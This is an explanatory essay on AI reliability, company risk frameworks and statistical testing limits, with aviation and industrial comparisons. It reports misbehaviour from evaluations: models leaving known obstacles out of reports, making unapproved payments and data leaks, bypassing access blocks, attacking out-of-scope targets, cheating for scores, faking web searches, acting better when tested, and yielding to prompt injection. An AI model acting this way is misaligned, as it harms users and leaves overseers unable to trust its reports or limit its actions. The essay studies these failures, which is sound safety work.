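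The calculation also assumes that no errors are corrected. If the model, or a program that checks its work, corrects 90% of errors before they do damage, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90%. Raising that chance to 99% would require correcting 99% of errors. Errors in code are easier to catch because programmers can run the code, see it crash and try again. Errors in a legal brief may not show up unless someone looks up the citations, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse even if the model detects the mistake at the next step.

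Error correction is probably a large part of why models can now finish tasks that take a person many hours, since such tasks contain far more than 100 steps. But it depends on the model reporting honestly when it gets stuck. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

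### Actions nobody authorised

OpenAI tested whether its models would take unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales software and web browsing. It deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unapproved payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra did in 3.4%. The rates were 8.0% and 3.0% with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval.

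The default instructions therefore helped the older model much more than the newer one. They reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but did not reduce its rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. Astra took no destructive actions in either version of the test.

Other tests in the same system card show a similar fall. When a simulated work environment blocked an action, for example with an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In an especially hard hacking exercise where OpenAI had planted a forbidden shortcut, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that a zero rate in these tests does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

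That caution was justified. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a full simulation on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, Astra did far better than Sol.

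The results do not strictly contradict each other. The Institute's figure counts only completed attacks, so it depends on a model's skill as well as its inclination to attack. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, whose failed attempts would not count. OpenAI's safeguards on the public version might also have stopped some of the attacks. Even so, nobody could have predicted the Institute's result from OpenAI's averages, and a framework has to deal with attacks that succeed, whatever the reason.

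Differences between companies are larger still. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often models cheat to get a high score instead of doing the assigned task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rates across 25 scenarios ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two of Anthropic's models at 4.1%. Google's larger Gemini 4 models were among the best on a different Gray Swan test, in which attackers hide instructions in the prompts. The attacks worked about 2% of the time on those models and 94.3% of the time on one of Nvidia's. A failure rate for "AI models" therefore means very little without the name of the model and the test.

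### Why the average says little about the worst case

Most of these rates come from deliberately difficult tests, so they overstate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that fewer than 0.01% of completions included certain unwanted actions taken to finish a user's task. That rate is reassuring for any one user, but across a billion completions it could still mean up to 100,000 such actions, and it doesn't show how bad the worst of them was.

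The average failure rate is also less useful when someone is attacking the model, because attackers can keep trying. OpenAI reports that in its own automated tests Astra resisted 99.79% of "indirect prompt injections", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks collected in earlier competitions against a version of Astra with its safeguards on. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

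The 8.5% figure over 15 attempts is an average over many kinds of harmful behaviour. If all the scenarios were equally difficult and the attempts independent, it would mean about 0.6% per attempt. But it could equally describe a model that is nearly immune to most attacks and fails almost every time against a few. An attacker who finds one of those few will reuse it, and their success rate could then be close to 100%.

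## How do company frameworks decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

To decide whether to release a model, a company needs both test results and a judgement about how much failure is acceptable. The leading developers mostly leave that judgement to their own executives. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a maximum probability of catastrophe in its 2026 policies.

The table compares their central wording with Google DeepMind's from February 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote and criticise the DeepMind wording in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, but the views are their own. A "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

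| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (May 2026) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | Risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Critical Capability Levels |
| Standard for going ahead | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | Residual risk within "acceptable levels" | A safety case that the company finds "adequate" |
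| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, on advice from its Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate corporate governance body" |
| Maximum probability of severe harm | None | None | None |

Meta's February 2025 framework also linked capability thresholds to particular measures. It described an approach meant to "adequately mitigate any significant risks that we identify", which leaves out risks that Meta fails to identify.

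xAI did give numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it made release conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check these limits more easily than "acceptable levels", but the limits are loose. If attempts were independent, someone who put ten restricted queries to a model that answered 1 in 20 would have a 40% chance of getting at least one answer.

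### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's rule used to be stricter. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Collman and colleagues describe the version from two months earlier as a commitment to pause development until the safeguards were ready. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic had already dropped one part of it, a 2023 undertaking to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

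Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

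The policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
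- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

So Anthropic may stop waiting once a rival catches up, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, as any company is, but this does not commit it to pausing.

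Reactions were divided. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls employees calling the earlier policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates the problem that a company can withdraw a voluntary guarantee.

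### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the dangers the company considered, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review.

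Anthropic says on its web page about the policy that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the policy does not require a probability, and it sets no figure at which the company would have to stop.

Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" as the standard for the industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover both ordinary use of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

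Anthropic also doesn't define how strong an argument has to be. It acknowledges that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and suggests that independent third parties should eventually judge. For now, Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is strong enough.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a company can give a number and still leave much to judgement. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

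"Double" here means making as much progress in one year as previously took two. If better algorithms and more computing power together had been worth a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes research speedups from AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes.

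METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The best estimate is just below the trigger, but the interval extends above it.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But they disagreed about whether those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, which they thought had plausibly happened already. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a separate question from whether its risk is acceptable.

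Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had said a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

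Crossing this threshold does not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company recommends measures for this level including security that could resist well-resourced attackers and controls on even its most senior staff. Its own plans are more modest and include research projects on security and comprehensive logs of all critical development work.

### OpenAI's holistic judgement

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

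Under the governance framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a risk tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then asks whether the residual risk is acceptable, after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". It does not define an acceptable level or say how large the margins are. The company does estimate the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, so it may have unpublished figures.

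OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail. This record is useful. For example, a company that accepts a risk because a filter stops most attacks can write down in advance that it will reconsider if someone finds a reliable way around the filter.

OpenAI treats a one-time test as only a lower bound on a model's ability, but it also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound cannot do this by itself, because a model that solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks might solve 60% with a better prompt. To conclude that the model is below the threshold, OpenAI has to assume how much users could improve its performance. Its safety margin, which it does not state, depends on that assumption.

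A model can reach the highest level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and still be sold. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company required stronger safeguards in response. It was already rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

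Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes one of OpenAI's newer safeguards, a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Because the 30 minutes start at detection, a monitor could meet this target and still miss most of the activity it should catch.

### Thresholds, added risk and benefits

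A capability threshold is the easiest acceptance rule to apply. A company can set it before the model exists, and a model that crosses it gives the company a reason to act before anyone gets hurt. But the threshold only determines when to add safeguards. The company still has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

One way to decide is to consider only the risk that the model adds to what is already available, so the answer depends on the baseline. In its tier for known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as technology improves. Anthropic may also use what it calls marginal risk analysis, which compares its systems with other AI systems, so the baseline changes as those systems do.

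Suppose a malicious novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with 2021 tools, 1.8% with a rival company's current model and 2% with a new model. The new model doubles the risk relative to 2021 but adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk from the rival's model. If five more companies then add 0.2 points each, one after another, each can call its own contribution small, though together they have raised the risk from 2% to 3%.

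A decent argument for the moving baseline is that a company may prevent very little harm by withholding a model if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one with weaker safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could collectively lower their standards. Anthropic limits its own use of the argument. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. If it also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

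Anthropic's overall test is whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so it can accept more risk from a model that might speed up medical research than from one that offers little. But the benefits and harms may fall on different people, and Anthropic earns money from the release. In marginal cases, it also considers how advancing the frontier contributes to its own mission and safety research. Deaths, cures and influence over policy have no common unit, so an outsider can't easily show that Anthropic weighed them wrongly.

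Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they build and test their systems, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. That is a good reason to improve safeguards, but a company deciding whether to release a system still has to estimate the risk with its current safeguards.

### Where ordinary errors appear

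Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework mentions hallucination. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems in high-stakes settings covers systems that someone has "inadvertently" directed towards sabotage. This refers to giving a system that goal by accident, so it does not cover ordinary errors. OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering them because its weapons category includes "attacks or accidents", which might include a false statement that led a laboratory to release a dangerous pathogen.

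Under OpenAI's tiers for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, greater reliability is a sign of danger, and the tiers do not cover hallucination. xAI's MASK limit does not cover it either, because the limit concerns dishonesty, and a model can state falsehoods without contradicting its own beliefs.

### How complete the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. By their standard, a company should state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then show that its safeguards keep the risk below that limit.

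Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model enables a biological attack. It estimates that 20 serious attackers a year will try to use the model, that each would have a 1% chance of success with the model's full help, and that none would succeed without it. With no safeguards, the company should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year (20 × 0.01). To reduce this to 0.001, the safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attackers. If there are really 200 attackers, the safeguards must stop 99.95%.

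No company in the assessment came close to a full account of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published quotations and reasons to support the scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to do. Many companies qualified important promises with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which would make it hard to prove that a promise had been broken.

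The percentages measure how closely the documents match SaferAI's idea of good risk management, not how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, that some of the scoring was subjective, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. One of them helped write the procedure they used as the standard. The assessment predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's 34% does not apply to the current version.

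### The chance of missing a danger

Collman and colleagues make a more fundamental objection. They argue that a framework should lead a company to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability, and the risk that remains after all its safeguards. They reviewed five companies' texts from December 2023 to March 2025 and found no process for making these estimates.

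Collman and colleagues illustrate the problem by inserting missing words into the companies' sentences. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models "reaching" a Critical Capability Level, which Collman and colleagues would change to "assessed as reaching" one. The two wordings differ when there is a false negative, meaning that a dangerous model passes its tests.

As an invented example, suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and its tests would miss that ability 10% of the time but never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If the model can hide the ability well enough that the tests miss it half the time, the chance after the same result is about 11%. A company that treats a clean result as proof that the ability is absent ignores this remaining risk.

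Collman and colleagues also criticise how companies handle dangers they don't yet understand. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. In the same policy, it called for a "compelling case" that no danger outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. The criticism seems right, because not understanding a danger is a poor reason to think it is small.

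The essay goes too far in places. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid numbers because an honest estimate would discourage investors and lead politicians to question whether the companies should exist. That may be true, but companies would also leave out numbers if nobody knew how to calculate them. The companies have since addressed some of the criticism. Anthropic now requires its Risk Reports to discuss the absolute risk that remains, and OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. But neither company's 2026 policy calls for a published estimate of how often its tests miss a danger.

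### The case for judgement

Developers reply that the science is too immature for precise rules, and Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that tests would give warning well before scaling up a model made it dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict so precisely. It also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It dropped the buffer and extended the interval to six months.

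Judgement has also become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the biological example above, nobody knows whether there are 20 serious attackers or 200, and a precise requirement based on a guess could give false comfort. Collman and colleagues still want companies to publish the guess and update it as they learn more. If companies publish a range, this seems better than just calling the risk "acceptable", because critics could more easily challenge the assumption about attackers.

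Some companies look for measurable targets that don't rely on absolute failure rates. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to look for serious ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters, and it set a goal of finding at least as many itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, after comparing results on its biological weapons filters from April to September. This is progress, but it does not show how many weaknesses both Anthropic and the outsiders missed.

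The appeal to immature science also accounts for only some of the gaps. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of problem: questions on which scientists have not reached a consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to carry out what experts already agree on. Estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic belongs to the first kind, but deciding who may veto a release does not. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between typical and best practice in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although doing so requires no advance in AI research.

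## What reliability standard would be needed, and how much testing would prove it?

In older hazardous industries, companies don't usually decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the permitted frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation. It states the limit as a number, so engineers can work out how much evidence would show that a system meets it. The strictest limits would require more evidence than anyone can collect by testing.

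### Where the numbers come from

The limit for airliners is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), where "catastrophic" means that the aircraft can no longer fly and land safely. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), regulators want such a failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it even once in the working life of all the aircraft of one type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights over that time, averaging about 90 minutes each. The upper end is 1.5 billion hours, so the rate has to be about one failure per billion hours.

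The target therefore depends on how bad the failure is and how much flying there will be. Regulators allow a failure that might kill a few passengers up to about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that only makes the crew's work much harder up to about once in 100,000.

Makers of industrial safety equipment use similar reasoning under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four "safety integrity levels", with separate limits for systems that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency valve, and systems that work continuously.

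| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once a year, and the operator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The emergency valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands (2 × 10⁻⁴), so it must meet level 3. If the reactor stood next to a town and the operator would tolerate only one explosion in 50,000 years, the valve would have to meet level 4.

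Under British safety law, a company that has met its numerical risk limit must still reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means taking every further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 is within the upper limit, but its operator would still have to fit a cheap alarm that halved the risk. Anthropic's test, that a model's benefits should justify its risks, is weaker in this respect because a very useful model could pass even if the company had left out a cheap safeguard.

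Public opinion can make a reliability target much stricter than accident statistics would suggest. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A self-driving car ten times safer would have about one, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 25 miles per hour. (Bloomfield and Rushby give 4 × 10⁻⁷, which looks like a slip.) But Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, who ran Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill ten times as many. If the public expects driverless cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the cars have to be about as reliable as airliners.

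A reliability target for a general-purpose AI model means little without a unit, such as requests or attackers, and the unit is hard to choose. Suppose a company will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack, and that the model receives a billion requests a day. If every request carried the same risk, the failure rate would have to stay below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per request. If the only danger came from 20 serious attackers a year, the safeguards could fail against 1 attacker in 200,000 and still meet the same tolerance.

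### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians who want 95% confidence rule out every p for which a clean run would have less than a 5% chance, so the largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

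(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. A single failure in the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

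Suppose a developer checks a model's replies to 10,000 typical requests and finds no dangerous ones. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At an illustrative volume of a billion requests a day, that rate would produce 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need to check three billion replies and find no dangerous ones.

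For the airliner's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires 3/10⁻⁹, or three billion, hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 342 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a shorter time of 115,000 years because they use a lower standard of proof. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even.

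Testing can prove easier targets. To show that an emergency valve meets the upper limit for level 4, a manufacturer would need 30,000 demands without a failure, which it could run on a test bench. Proof is much harder in the case of the 20 attackers. To show that safeguards fail against fewer than 1 attacker in 200,000, a developer would need 600,000 failed attacks by people as skilled and persistent as the real ones.

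The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters for AI because developers often use another model to grade the answers.

### How aviation gets past the limit

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among software engineers. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, concluded that it was infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software statistically. Running several independently written programs side by side did not solve the problem, because showing that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

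Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing, including good engineering practice and how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. They found that combining such evidence helps, but not enough to validate the highest reliability targets for complex software. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours even if no one can demonstrate it.

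Airliners nevertheless fly with software that has had far less than 342,000 years of testing, and their safety record is excellent. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that engineers already have reason to trust the software before it runs. They identify the hazards, write requirements to deal with them, and check that the design and the program meet those requirements. Suppose this work makes them 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about another 10n hours without a failure.

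They can also build confidence in stages. Few copies of a new system are in service in its first year, so it might need only 100,000 safe hours that year, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The first year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second year.

Nearly all the confidence this method gives was there before testing began. If an engineer starts out 95% confident that the system has no faults, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is at least 96%, whatever failure rate a faulty version would have. An engineer who started with no prior knowledge would put the chance at only 1 in 11.

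This argument is hard to apply to AI because the 95% depends on a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts work, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, similarly points to the lack of an established theory of how deep-learning models generalise to new cases. Releasing a model in stages is still sensible, but a month without incident among a few testers is much weaker evidence about the next month, with ten times as many users, than it would be for a well-understood flight computer. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather put simpler, better-understood systems around the AI, so that safety depends less on the model.

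### Why AI breaks the assumptions

AI developers can run trials more quickly and cheaply than aircraft manufacturers. A service that handles a billion requests a day reaches three billion in three days. But a person or program would have to check all three billion replies for failures, and real users would be exposed to the risk in the meantime, which defeats the purpose of testing if the harm is irreversible.

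Attackers cause a deeper problem because the 3/n bound does not cover requests they deliberately make unlike the tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even ordinary changes of wording can make a large difference. They asked another model to reword harmful questions without trying to trick anyone. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The lower figure is too small to check by brute force, but the increase is still very large. A developer would have learned almost nothing about the second wording from thousands of clean trials with the first.

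An attacker can also get a harmful answer by repeating a question, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and so its answers vary. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When they let it choose at random and asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A benchmark that asks each question once would have missed most of these failures.

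Use also changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied bad behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For the typical category of bad behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but such changes are part of normal operation. A test covers the model, instructions and users of a particular week, and all of these may have changed a month later.

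Testing then has to start again with each new model, because a clean record for the old model does not put a bound on the new one's failure rate. Williams and colleagues studied four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, a faster pace than any aircraft manufacturer sets in replacing its flight software. The old record is still a rough guide. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, 9 of the 20 kinds of bad behaviour they tracked stayed within a factor of 1.5 of their earlier rates, and the other 11 changed by more. New kinds can also appear. "Calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, began with GPT-5.1.

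Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. If so, even a very long run of tests without a failure may be weak evidence that the model is reliable.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can't run billions of tests, so several groups have tried to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a query still has some probability of producing a harmful answer even if it didn't produce one when tested. The paper calls this the query's elicitation probability. A tester who tries two queries once each may get two refusals, even if one query would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion.

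Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for the highest scores

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

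where ψ is now the score that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

With the probabilities written as powers of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about −2.7 for one query in 10,000 and about −1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test of 1,000.

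Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries about how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query, which is a real improvement because underestimates are the dangerous mistakes.

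Even so, the method falls far short of demonstrating the reliability that aviation demands. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and expected a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million. They also assumed that queries in deployment would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt.

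Their method needs the elicitation probability of each query, which takes many samples to measure when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100 from the unsafe version and 1 in a million from the real model, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They tested only small models and single questions, and relied on another model to judge which answers were harmful.

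Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model to produce them more often. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs for a 10% standard error. After the retraining, which took 38,400 runs, each estimate needed only 128 more. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ on the smaller of their two models, 95% of the estimates were typically accurate to within a factor of about 15.

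This is impressive, but the events were simple ones, such as one particular word appearing in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probability by another route, which is impossible for something like an agent deleting a company's database. Slightly more complicated events were much harder. When the text had to contain three given words in any order, the method reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, and for the more common combinations it needed more computation than ordinary sampling. Worryingly, if the retrained model never finds one of the ways a failure can happen, the estimate leaves that way out, and the statistical check on the samples may still show no problem.

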